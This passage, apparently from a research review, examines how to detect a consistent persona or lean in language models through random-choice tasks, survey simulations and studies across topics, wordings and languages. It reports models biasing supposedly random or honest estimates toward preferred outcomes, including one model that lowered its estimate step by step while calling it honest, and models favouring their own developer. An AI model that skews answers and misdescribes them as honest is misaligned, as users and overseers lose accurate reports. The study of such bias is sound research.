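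The correlations measure how closely the choices follow the ratings, but not how large the bias is. With 10,000 pairs, each activity appears about 200 times, so its selection rate has a sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the true rates followed the ratings exactly, a standard deviation of only 5 points in those rates would produce a correlation of 0.82. A logistic regression of each choice on the difference between the two ratings would measure the size of the bias directly, in log-odds, the same unit as the preference effect in the coin example.

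It is also unclear what kind of preference this is, since a model might avoid the nightclub to protect the user's money and health. Betley and colleagues therefore had the models rate how good each activity would be for the user. These welfare ratings predicted the choices almost as well as the preference ratings did for GPT-5.5 (0.80 against 0.82 at the extra-high setting), and slightly better for Opus 4.8 without tools (0.54 against 0.46). The two ratings differed for some activities, such as a tour of a slaughterhouse, which models seldom picked and which received a low preference rating but an average welfare rating. Once the researchers controlled for welfare, preference was the better predictor in most of the biased conditions, but they don't rule out the welfare explanation because the two sets of ratings are so similar.

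The models' behavior would count as a lean in the ordinary sense under either explanation, since the user asked for a random choice and the models did not provide one. A persona test, though, needs a different scoring key for each explanation. For example, a protective persona should also exaggerate the risks of nightclubs when nobody is planning to visit one.

### Whether the same preferences appear elsewhere

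Betley and colleagues tested the same model families on other tasks, using the swapped design with different preferences. One task asks for an estimate, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause if it isn't, or the other way round. The threshold is the model's median estimate when the prompt mentions no bet, so the estimates of a model that ignored the bet would exceed the threshold half the time.

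Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that benefited the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. In one run with Opus 4.6, an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model moved its estimate from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest.

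In the other tasks, the prompts vary the name of a company or model that should make no difference to the answer.

| Task | What changes | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI investment bubble bursts | Company the user may invest in | Favours Anthropic | No bias | Slightly against Google |
| Chance that language models lead to human-level AI | Company tagged in a tweet | Favours Anthropic | No bias | Slightly against Google |
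| Research papers relevant to a job offer | The user's current and prospective employers | Favours Anthropic | No bias | Slightly against Google |
| Picking the best of four answers | Model named as the author | Favours Anthropic | Favours OpenAI on one of two datasets | Not tested |

Claude favors its own developer in all four tasks. A persona would produce this kind of agreement across topics, but four tasks are few, and three of them ask fairly similar questions about companies. Betley and colleagues also developed most of their tasks on Claude models and chose them partly because they showed a bias in early trials, which makes consistent results for Claude more likely than on tasks chosen without seeing any results. The biases are mostly small, and in the last task the bias could come from an expectation that the named author is more capable.

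The leisure preferences appear in only one task, so the study can't show whether they carry over to other tasks. A model that avoids hunting trips when asked for a random choice might also simulate Americans who are too critical of hunting, but testing this would require survey questions about hunting.

A strong bias on one task also does not imply a strong bias on another. GPT-5.5 followed its preferences more closely than Opus 4.8 when choosing activities, but the bet biased it much less. A good cause may have more effect on one model and a pleasant weekend more effect on the other. Betley and colleagues warn that their tests cannot distinguish a model with weak values from one whose values seldom affect its answers.

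### When a model always gives the same answer

A model's random choices also have to vary before an experimenter can measure their bias. Jang and colleagues found that post-trained models' choices often barely vary. They told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. They also asked for a number that should be 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. It answered 1 every time, which met the ban on 2, 3 and 4 but not the even split between 1 and 5.

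Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. With the 70/30 instruction, the log probabilities of the two answers differed by 14.75, so the likelier answer was about 2.5 million times as probable as the other. The correct ratio of 7 to 3 corresponds to a difference of only 0.85. Reaching it would require a temperature of about 17 (14.75 / 0.85), but OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2.

To find out where this comes from, Jang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of three open models. Each model drew from five distributions: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, an even choice among five options, and two uneven distributions over five options. The table gives the average total variation distance (TV) from the target.

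| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

All three base models did poorly on both uneven five-option distributions. On average, post-training made every family worse, but it improved Llama on the 70/30 choice, where TV fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

The comparison has a flaw, because the base models saw three worked examples and the post-trained models saw only an instruction. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with a fixed prompt. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its post-trained version, then added different fractions of the difference to the base model. For Qwen, the TV rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it, and reached 0.519 with 125%. OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, showed the same trend,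 so the prompts don't account for the effect.

OLMo-2 is especially useful because its developers released a version after each stage of post-training:

| Version of OLMo-2 | Average TV |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example replies | 0.321 |
| After training on preferred and rejected replies | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

Each stage builds on the previous one, so the figures don't show what any stage would do alone. Extra training in itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because a version of Qwen with much more pre-training on code had a TV of 0.168, slightly better than the ordinary base model's 0.203.

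The models have the information they need. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the probabilities or write a list of 20 draws, its average total variation distance from the target was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when it made one draw at a time. Six attempts to correct the single draws through the prompt, and another that walked the model through a sampling algorithm, left the error at 0.43 or higher. The model put the 20 items in almost the same order every time, so the lists are not really random samples. It seems to construct a list with the right proportions. The large error returned when the model was asked for a list of one draw.

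### Why concentration is not a persona

A model that always gives the same answer may not have a preference between the tasks. If it says "heads" every time, its TV is 0.50 in both versions of the swapped test. Its keyed deviation is +0.50 when heads leads to the preferred task and −0.50 when tails does, which averages zero. A model that always names the outcome leading to the preferred task has the same TV, but its keyed deviation is +0.50 in both versions, which does suggest a preference.

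The models' favourite answers don't look like the traits of a character either. When asked to draw a number from 1 to 100, GPT-5.4 favoured 73, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured 47, and DeepSeek's model favoured 1. GPT-4o's favourite changed whenever the instructions excluded it or gave another option a higher probability.

Sampling can also miss a preference when a model nearly always gives the same answer. When Jang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flip a fair coin, it gave the same side every time. If it did that in both versions of a swapped test, sampled answers could not show whether a preference had moved the underlying probability from 99.999% to 99.9%. This is a good reason to read the token probabilities, as Marks and colleagues did with the same model. Sampling is more useful for models whose answers vary more. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a total variation distance of only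 0.055 on the coin flip, though it did much worse on other distributions.

A more difficult problem is that concentration can exaggerate a preference. If a base model gives the preferred outcome a probability of 52%, its preference effect is 0.08. If post-training multiplied all its log-odds by 15, the effect would become 1.20 and the probability 77%. The base model would look neutral and the post-trained model biased, although post-training had only amplified a small existing preference.

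We can check this with the label effect, because sharpening should multiply it by the same factor. Here are two invented models post-trained from the same base model.

| | Label effect | Preference effect |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Post-trained model 1 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| Post-trained model 2 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

In the first post-trained model, both effects are 15 times as large as in the base model, so sharpening alone could explain the change. In the second, the label effect is 3 times as large and the preference effect is 15 times as large, so something must have increased the preference in particular. The check needs reasonably precise estimates from the base model, because dividing by an effect close to zero gives an unstable ratio.

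### Letting the model judge an outside draw

Another way to avoid concentration is to have an ordinary program make the random draw instead of the model. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) does this by adapting rejection sampling, a standard statistical method. The program proposes a 0 or a 1. The model then receives a prompt describing the target distribution, the distribution the proposal was drawn from and the proposed value, and decides whether to accept the value. The program keeps proposing values until the model accepts one.

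If the target gives 1 a probability of p and the program proposes it with probability q, the correct rule is:

chance of accepting 1 = p / (M × q)

chance of accepting 0 = (1 − p) / (M × (1 − q))

Here M is the larger of p/q and (1 − p)/(1 − q), which keeps both acceptance probabilities at or below 1. For a target of 70% and a program that flips a fair coin, M is 1.4. The model should accept every 1 and about 43% of the 0s.

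The model still has to make a random decision about the zeros, but its errors were much smaller than when it drew directly. Xiao and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 101 probabilities from 0 to 1. Averaged over four ways of describing the distribution, its mean TV was about 0.20 for direct draws and 0.06 with their method. For direct draws, stating the probabilities of both outcomes instead of only the probability of 1 cut the error roughly in half when the two were given in the better order. Longer reasoning did not help consistently across models.

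Their outcomes had no consequences attached, so the results don't measure preferences. But the method could make a useful persona test. With a fair coin as both the target and the source of proposals, M is 1, so the model doesn't need to produce any randomness and should accept every flip. Any rejection is then an error, and a preference would appear as more rejections of one outcome. For example, a model that accepted every flip in favour of its preferred task and only 60% of the others would end up with the preferred task 62.5% of the time. The experimenter would have to swap heads and tails between the tasks, in case the model accepts one more readily than the other.

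### What the choice of consequences leaves open

A known-target task can reveal a model's preferences only about the things the experimenter attaches to its outcomes. The experiments so far have used harmful requests, good causes, AI companies and weekend activities, which have little to do with the political and cultural questions in most surveys. But the list of activities used by Betley and colleagues does include a rally in support of the police and a march to defund them, and a pro-Israel rally and a pro-Palestine protest. A researcher could use many such matched pairs, decide in advance which side counts as left-wing, and test whether a model's random choices favor the same side as its simulated survey answers. This would need a new experiment, because 100 activities make 4,950 pairs, and any particular pair would turn up only about twice in 10,000 draws.

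The result also depends on how the experimenter measures preferences. Noisy ratings make a real preference look smaller. If the ratings reflect something else, such as concern for the user or the way a typical person talks about an activity, the experimenter may find a consistent lean and mistake it for the model's preference. It is therefore worth measuring preferences in at least two ways, such as asking for ratings and letting the model choose between tasks, and using only the tasks on which the measures agree.

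Finally, a prompt about a coin is still a story, and a model may predict the outcome that fits the story. Someone who contrasts a pleasant task with a terrible one might be setting up a joke or a narrow escape. A post-trained model may also have learned that users mostly ask for harmless things. Either could make the model lean towards the harmless task even if it has no preference. The experimenter can reduce this risk by choosing pairs of ordinary tasks that differ little except in the model's own ratings. A useful control is a pair that most people would rate very differently but the model rates about the same. If the model still favours the outcome that people would like better, the story probably explains the lean.

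## What studies have found across topics, wordings and languages

Most studies of models' opinions examined which people a model resembles or whether its answers stay the same when the prompt changes. Few recorded the direction in which the answers differed from a target. Their results are useful, but each study covers only part of the persona test.

### Topics

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models with American opinion on 1,498 questions. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains questions and human answers from 15 Pew Research Center polls, sorted into 23 topics. They took the probabilities each model gave to the answer letters and measured the Wasserstein distance between these and the answers of all respondents and of 60 demographic groups. The standard prompt named no population, so the distances show whose opinions a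 model's default answers resemble.

A distance doesn't show which way a model deviates, but the closest group gives a rough direction. If 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives support a policy, a model that supports it more than half the time is closer to the liberals. All four base models were closest to moderates overall. Of the five models that developers had tuned on human feedback, only OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to liberals.

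Santurkar and colleagues tested whether each model stayed closest to the same group across topics. They calculated the share of topics on which a model's closest group was also its closest group overall, then averaged that share over attributes such as ideology, income and education. The averages ranged from 0.56 to 0.62 for the base models and from 0.39 to 0.58 for the tuned models. The two models closest to liberals overall matched conservatives best on religion.

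These low scores may partly reflect how strict the measure is. For text-davinci-002, the alignment score, where 1 means identical distributions, was 0.767 with liberals, 0.763 with moderates and 0.734 with very conservative people. With gaps this small, a model's closest match could switch between liberals and moderates even if the model stayed left of the average American on every topic, and each switch away from its overall closest match would lower its consistency score. Base models can also score fairly well without a leaning. Later work on census questions found that models whose answers are spread almost evenly across the options most resemble the group whose own answers are most evenly spread. That may often be the same group on different topics.

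The reversal on religion is more informative, but it doesn't rule out a general lean. If a model deviates 0.08 to the left on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across topics, it should lean right on about two of 23 topics. A keyed deviation for each topic would show whether the reversal fits this expected variation or whether left–right is the wrong axis for the model.

Some of the studies described earlier compare a model with a target distribution and report the direction of its deviations. On Chapala and colleagues' election-survey questions, GPT-4.1-mini leaned fairly steadily towards socially desirable answers. Boelaert and colleagues found biases that varied randomly from topic to topic. The two studies used different models and questions, and a model could well lean towards desirable answers without having a consistent political position.

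*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Rozado as evidence that models' political biases have the same direction on different questionnaires. Agreement between questionnaires is better evidence than one result, but they place a model on a political spectrum without comparing it to a population. They may also cover the same topics and share any imbalance in how they word their statements.

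*Randomness, Not Representation* tests whether a few cultural dimensions predict the rest. Five models answered a values survey as residents of 65 countries, and the researchers grouped the countries by their simulated answers. Groupings based on one or two of the survey's six dimensions agreed with the grouping based on all six barely better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so low agreement between dimensions doesn't show that the models are less coherent than people. Agreement rose above 0.8 with more dimensions, but some of that rise is automatic, because a grouping based on five dimensions shares most of its data with one based on six. The test also measures only how countries resemble each other, so a bias that shifted every country's answers equally would not change the groups.

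### Fifty models and 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) asked a much broader set of questions in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires on subjects such as personality, values, empathy and well-being. They presented one statement per request and asked for a number on the questionnaire's scale. For each questionnaire, they combined a model's answers into one score, using the weights that best captured how the models differed. They then standardised the scores and ran a principal component analysis on the 50-by-45 table.

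The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models, and the second for 12.0%. In a table of random numbers of the same size, the first component would account for only about 8%, so the models clearly differ along some broad dimension. Thirty-two of the 45 questionnaire scores correlated with the first component at more than 0.5 in absolute value.

Plisiecki and colleagues investigated what the dimension means in three ways, one of which was to predict how agreement with each of 1,324 statements correlated with it, based on the meanings of the words in the statement. Agreement with statements about bodily symptoms and distress, with words such as "dizziness" and "grief", tended to correlate more positively with the dimension, but word meanings explained only about 7% of the variation.

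Second, they asked the models to answer as a typical human and compared how much the models disagreed with each other under the two prompts. Disagreement fell on some items, including ones about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score that gave more weight to such items correlated at 0.86 with the first component. This suggests that models differ partly in how readily they claim human experiences for themselves.

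Three psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 statements on six properties, and 289 of the statements had usable data from the models. Models high on the component tended to agree more with statements about inner life and less with socially desirable ones. With all six properties in the analysis, the standardised coefficients were 0.23 for inner-life content and −0.41 for social desirability. Together, the properties explained 22% of the variation in how strongly statements were related to the component. A general habit of agreeing could contribute to this pattern, but it would not by itself explain why some statements, including ones about loneliness and impulsivity, correlated negatively with the component.

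The analysis compares models with one another, so it would miss a trait that all 50 shared. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.34, about two standard deviations below the average model, in the direction of denying inner experience and giving desirable answers. Because the analysis has no human target, this score doesn't measure how far GPT-5.4-Pro is from people.

The component could still suggest a scoring key for a persona test. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on it, far from GPT-5.4-Pro, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 5.52 and −7.54. An experimenter could choose two models with very different scores and test whether their simulated respondents also differ in how much inner experience they report. The respondents may not differ, because models disagreed less about many of these items when asked to answer as a typical human. A model that does not claim a rich inner life for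 itself can still predict that people usually report one.

### Wordings and answer formats

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The test places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. It has no human target distribution to compare a model's answers with, but the axes show which way the answers lean.

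GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model answered the questions in ten wordings that differed by only a few words. Both models were on the libertarian left every time, but their positions within it varied widely. The table shows two of the larger changes, where negative scores mean left or libertarian.

| Model | Wording | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Asks for its "perspective" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
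| Mistral | Asks how it "perceives" the statement | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Asks how it "perceives" the statement | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Asks it to "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |

These shifts are larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. Changing the wording also switched Mistral between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 on 23. The direction of the overall lean was therefore much more stable than its size or the individual answers. A modest lean plus a lot of noise would produce this pattern.

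If a test is unbalanced, a habit of agreeing or disagreeing could also make a model's answers lean consistently in one direction. Röttger and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Hartmann and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a version of the test with every statement negated. Negation reverses which answer is left-wing, so a habit of agreeing would push the score to the opposite side. GPT-3.5 stayed on the libertarian left but moved substantially towards the centre. Such a habit seems to have exaggerated the model's original lean but not to account for all of it.

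Changing the answer format had a larger effect. Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral, to write short opinion pieces that clearly agreed or disagreed with each statement, then used GPT-4 to classify the results. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in writing. Mistral did the same for 23 statements. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement.

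On the economic axis, about two-thirds of GPT-3.5's changes and 70% of Mistral's were from left to right. On the social axis, 85% of GPT-3.5's changes and 69% of Mistral's were from authoritarian to libertarian. A shift in ideology towards the libertarian right could produce this pattern, but so could a general tendency to disagree. If the economic statements a model had agreed with were mostly left-wing and the social ones mostly authoritarian, disagreeing with some of them at random would make it more right-wing and more libertarian. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 200 written answers and found that 79% disagreed with the statement and 16% agreed. The two explanations are hard to separate without matched pairs of opposite statements.

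Many of the models also declined to take a side unless the prompt required it. When given the four options and no further instruction, three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the most compliant model failed to choose on about a quarter of the statements. In 95% of a sample of these invalid responses, the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion. The scores therefore reflect forced choices. Asking a model how a named population answered should cause fewer refusals, because the question isn't about the model's own view.

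Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about stability. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions, including paraphrases and translations, on more than 300 topics. They classed each answer as supporting or opposing the topic, or as neutral where the question allowed it. Their measure of inconsistency, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if a model's answers never change and about 0.46 if they switch completely between support and opposition.

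Large models were fairly consistent across paraphrases, related questions and answer formats. Across related questions on the same topic, the average inconsistency was 0.19 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, 0.12 for its base version, and 0.29 for 84 people who answered questions on American topics. The human figure is not quite comparable, because the researchers had the models' probabilities but only a single choice from each person. Someone torn 60–40 still has to choose a side, so a small change of mind can look like a complete reversal.

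The base model's better score also needs careful interpretation, because a base model whose answers are close to an even split will look consistent even when it changes sides. If its support for a topic moves from 45% to 55% between two questions, its inconsistency score is only about 0.04, compared with 0.38 for a move from 5% to 95%.

Moore and colleagues also found that models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones. Consistency also varied among controversial topics. The Llama 3 chat model's inconsistency was about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and zero on women's rights. Part of the gap between uncontroversial and controversial topics may come from how the questions were worded. In the English questions about uncontroversial American topics, "yes" meant support 94% of the time, so a model that always answered yes would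 look very consistent. On controversial topics, "yes" meant support only 65% of the time, so the same model's answers would contradict each other.

These results measure how consistently a model repeats its answers across prompts, with no human target or left–right key. The related questions also stay within one topic, so a model that always supported gun control and always opposed abortion rights would score perfectly, even though a left–right key would give those positions opposite signs.

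*Randomness, Not Representation* compares how much question format changes a model's answers with how much people's answers differ between countries. Across 180 questions answered by people in 15 countries, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the options, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often changed a model's answers by more than this. The comparison doesn't measure whether a model's answers deviated from a country's in a consistent direction.

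The researchers also tested preferences indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked the five models which letters they preferred. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before answering significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. Changing its role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach also significantly changed the ratings, but on a different set of three. Preferences about power distance, meaning how far a culture accepts hierarchy, were the most stable.

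The reported effect sizes for these changes reach 0.77, but they are hard to interpret. The formula for changes between two conditions multiplies each condition's average by its share of the sample before subtracting. With equal samples, the result is half the difference between the averages, and with unequal samples it can be above zero even when the averages are identical. The table also omits the signs of the effects, so readers cannot tell whether the preferences reversed or only weakened.

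In one study, an apparent preference disappeared when the response options changed. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier reported, from forced choices between two options, that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* describes a similar comparison of 11 countries on two response scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others when it had four options and no midpoint, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when the researchers added that option.

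The forced choice might have revealed a small preference that the midpoint hid, or it might have created one from how the model breaks ties. We can't tell which from this result alone. If the preference is real, it should also appear in a survey simulation when the model answers ordinary questions that do not ask it to rank nationalities. Newer models are steadier in at least some settings, such as the moral dilemmas in Huang's 2026 study.

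### Languages

GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues introduced in 2023, extended this kind of comparison beyond the United States by combining questions from Pew's polls and the World Values Survey. Moore and colleagues report that it showed Claude was biased towards American answers. As with OpinionQA, identifying the population a model most resembles indicates the direction of its deviations only indirectly.

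To isolate the effect of language, an experimenter has to translate the same question without changing the population it concerns. Moore and colleagues did this in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, so a question about the United States, for example, was still about the United States in every language. The large models' answers were fairly consistent across the translations, though GPT-4 generated both the questions and the translations, and imperfect translation could have added some noise.

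If a model gives nearly the same distribution of answers in two languages, and the target is also the same, its deviations from the target must be nearly the same in size and direction. For the persona test, consistent answers across translations therefore imply that errors on individual items would repeat across languages, but not that errors on different items are in the same direction.

Other studies change the language and the target together. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compares models' answers with countries' scores on six cultural dimensions, and reports that prompting in a country's own language usually brings the answers closer to that country's scores. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe a similar result by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, who tested seven models on 64 countries in eight languages. The improvement was modest, and the models still matched the United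 States, Chile and Northern Ireland best.

If a model's answers are closer to the target distribution in the local language, the model could still have one persona whose lean is the same but weaker in, for example, Spanish. A skew in English text could also explain the difference without any persona. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need the sign of the remaining deviation in each language.

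The 2025 evaluation also found that a model's answers for different countries clustered near the middle of almost every dimension. Here are invented scores from 0 to 100 for three countries and two models.

| Country's real score | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 55 |
| 50 | 50 | 65 |
| 80 | 60 | 75 |
| Average deviation | 0 | +15 |

Both models understate the differences between countries by the same amount, but only Model 2 has a shared lean. The finding that answers cluster near the middle seems to fit Model 1 better. As with survey items, telling the two models apart requires countries on both sides of the midpoint.

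### Assigned roles

A persona test that uses simulated people should also vary who the model is playing. To support the single-persona explanation, the Assistant's own opinions would have to show up in the answers of both conservative and liberal respondents.

Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models with national survey data on two cultural axes, one running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, every model was on the self-expression and secular side, whichever culture the prompt named. *Randomness, Not Representation* describes the same study as finding a consistent bias towards self-expression but considerable variation on the secular axis. The two descriptions agree on self-expression, so a common direction is better supported on that axis. In later versions, naming the country improved the match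 for 71–81% of countries but did not completely remove the bias.

Santurkar and colleagues asked models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 American groups. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to those of the group they were playing. In most cases, the match improved by about the same amount for every group, so a model that matched liberals best by default still matched them best when it played each group. An Assistant with liberal opinions could cause this, but so could flattened answer distributions, which fit some groups better than others.

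*Randomness, Not Representation* reports worse results for countries. When models answered as residents of 15 countries, they were on average 6.1 times as far from human answers as the countries were from each other. A prompt that the researchers optimised with example answers reduced this ratio to 1.9. The ratio may exaggerate the problem, because the models ran at temperature zero and normally gave one option per question, while a national average can fall between options. It also doesn't show the direction of the deviations. A two-dimensional plot of the answers shows the models scattered away from the human cluster, but it cannot show whether they deviated in the same direction on any particular trait.

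In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how varied a simulated population is. They gave eight post-trained models 1,144 invented characters, each with 26 attributes such as age, politics and hobbies. The models completed a 44-item personality test, rated 131 moral scenarios and wrote self-introductions. Answers from 2,058 Americans served as a reference for the personality test.

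Persona collapse, a loss of variety among simulated people, has been measured in three ways. Each set of 44 answers is treated as a point in space, and coverage is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person nearby. Uniformity measures whether the simulated people form clumps. Complexity estimates how many independent dimensions their answers vary along. The human data had a complexity of 14.4, while all but one of the models scored between 4.6 and 7.3. Adding more simulated people hardly helped.

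None of these measures is a keyed deviation. Coverage falls if all the simulated people move together in one direction, but it also falls if they crowd into the middle or spread out at random. The individual models show how different the causes can be:

- CoSER-Llama-8B, a model tuned for role-play, chose the midpoint for 83.7% of its personality answers. Its coverage was only 0.16, but a midpoint habit is enough to explain this.
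- MiniMax-M2-Her had a coverage of 0.06, the lowest of all, even though its answers were more complex than people's. It barely followed the assigned traits and used the five options almost equally often, so its answers were probably mostly noise.
- Qwen3-32B followed the assigned traits very closely but exaggerated them. Characters with high and low levels of a trait differed by 13.7 standard deviations on average.

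Xiao and colleagues compare that last figure with typical differences between human groups of 0.1 to 0.5. This overstates the contrast, because their characters are high or low on a trait by definition. If we split people into thirds by a normally distributed trait, the top and bottom thirds would differ by about 4 standard deviations. Five of the eight models exceeded 6, so they do exaggerate. But unlike an underlying personality, this exaggeration pushes characters assigned high and low levels in opposite directions, so the errors would largely cancel in an average over all the characters.

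The moral scenarios are more suggestive of a common position. A character's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's ratings. On 17 of the 131 scenarios, Qwen3-4B gave the same rating for all 1,144 characters. The model may be applying the Assistant's moral judgement whatever role it plays, or it may prefer one point on the scale. If the fixed ratings were all near the midpoint, they would be little evidence for or against a persona. Ratings that were consistently stricter or more lenient than people's would be evidence for one, but the study has no human ratings of the same scenarios.

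Even the human personality data do not give the 1,144 characters a proper target. The researchers combined the characters' attributes freely instead of sampling them from the American population, so there is no reason to expect their average to match the American average. A separate plot in the paper avoids this problem because the researchers gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 real respondents. The simulated answers formed distinct clusters, while the human answers were spread evenly. Each simulated person has a real counterpart, so subtracting the human average from the simulated average on each trait would show whether the simulated answers are also shifted in one direction.

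Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik, a Polish model, on the answers of the five demographic groups it had simulated worst. All five improved, and their error fell by 16.8% on average. Older Americans had been among the groups with the largest errors, but after training the worst were all older Chinese people. If a single lean had caused both groups' errors, training on one might have helped the other. The results can't settle whether there was such a lean, because the error measures how far the model's answers are from a group's but not in which direction. The same lean could have made the model too liberal for one group and too conservative for another whose views lay on the other side of it.

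### The missing measurement

The table compares the main studies by what they can contribute to a persona test.

| Study | Human target | Direction | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | American polls | Only through the closest group | Agreement across topics |
| Plisiecki and colleagues | None | Relative to other models | Agreement across models |
| Röttger and colleagues | None | Left–right and libertarian–authoritarian | Repetition across prompts |
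| Moore and colleagues | None | None | Repetition across prompts and languages |
| *Randomness, Not Representation* | Surveys from 15 countries | None | Repetition across prompts |
| Xiao and colleagues | American personality data | None | Variety across roles |

None of these studies measures keyed deviations from a named population's answers while varying topic, wording and language in the same model. Moore and colleagues come closest in design, but their generated questions have no survey answers to use as a target. Santurkar and colleagues have survey answers for 1,498 questions, but they tested models only in English and mostly with prompts that name no population.

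The two designs would be fairly easy to combine. A researcher could take Pew questions with a clear political direction, translate them into several languages, and ask a model in each language how American adults answered. Balanced statements and reversed options would remove the response habits, and the researcher could base assigned roles on real respondents' profiles. Adding a key to the existing OpinionQA results would be an easier first step because it needs no new human data. It could show whether the liberal-looking models leaned left on most of the 23 topics or only on enough of them to make liberals the closest group overall.

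## Telling a persona from a skewed training corpus

Corpus skew is the most serious alternative explanation to a persona. A pure predictor trained mostly on text by left-wing Americans would overstate support for higher taxes, immigration and gun control, and balancing the statements or reversing the options would not remove that lean.

### Whose answers models resemble

Most of the evidence about who writes models' training text is indirect. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) sampled 1,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT to each World Values Survey question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. For each nation, they correlated the average human answers with GPT's across 262 variables. GPT's answers were less similar to those of people in nations more culturally distant from the United States (r = −0.70 across 49 nations). They were more similar to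 those of people in more developed nations (r = 0.85) and in nations where a larger share of people use the internet (r = 0.69).

A skewed corpus would produce that pattern, since almost half of the world's population had no internet access in 2023. Atari and colleagues consider the training data the most likely cause, but did not measure or change that data. Rich, connected countries differ from others in many ways, and they may also supply most of the people who rate replies during post-training.

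Qi, Papyshev and colleagues tested the corpus explanation more directly in *Whose Values Prevail?*. They told GPT-3.5 Instruct to answer as an average person in an unnamed country, gave it 47 questions from the same survey, and measured how far its answers were from real answers in 64 countries. National income was the strongest predictor of a good match. They checked whether three stand-ins for a country's share of the training text could explain the link between income and match. The number of internet users, which seems the most direct of the three, was unrelated to the match, and the percentage of people online did not explain a significant part of the link. Only a rating of internet freedom did, with an indirect effect of 0.15 or 0.20 depending on the prompt, compared with a remaining direct effect of income of 0.44 or 0.53. The stand-ins therefore explain the smaller part of the bias,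 but they are crude, and a better measure of the corpus might explain more.

Other studies also find that models' default answers are Western, but they differ on which part of the West the answers resemble. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that five GPT models resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models that answered as a "typical person" resembled Catholic European countries. The developer's own country seems to matter less. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested American, Polish and Chinese models, and none was closest to its home country, which is consistent with developers everywhere using similar text.

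*Which Humans?* reports one result that a skewed corpus doesn't explain well. In a principal component analysis of the survey answers, GPT was an outlier from all the human populations on the third and fourth components. A component is a weighted sum of answers, so any mixture of national averages must score between the lowest- and highest-scoring nations. If GPT scored outside that range, no reweighting of nations can explain it. A response habit could explain it, as could a corpus written by people who are unlike their compatriots.

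### The reweighting test

The same reasoning gives a general test. For example, two groups, A and B, might each make up half of a population and answer two survey items differently.

| Share answering yes | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Group B | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Population | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Mixture with weight 0.75 on A | 0.70 | 0.40 |

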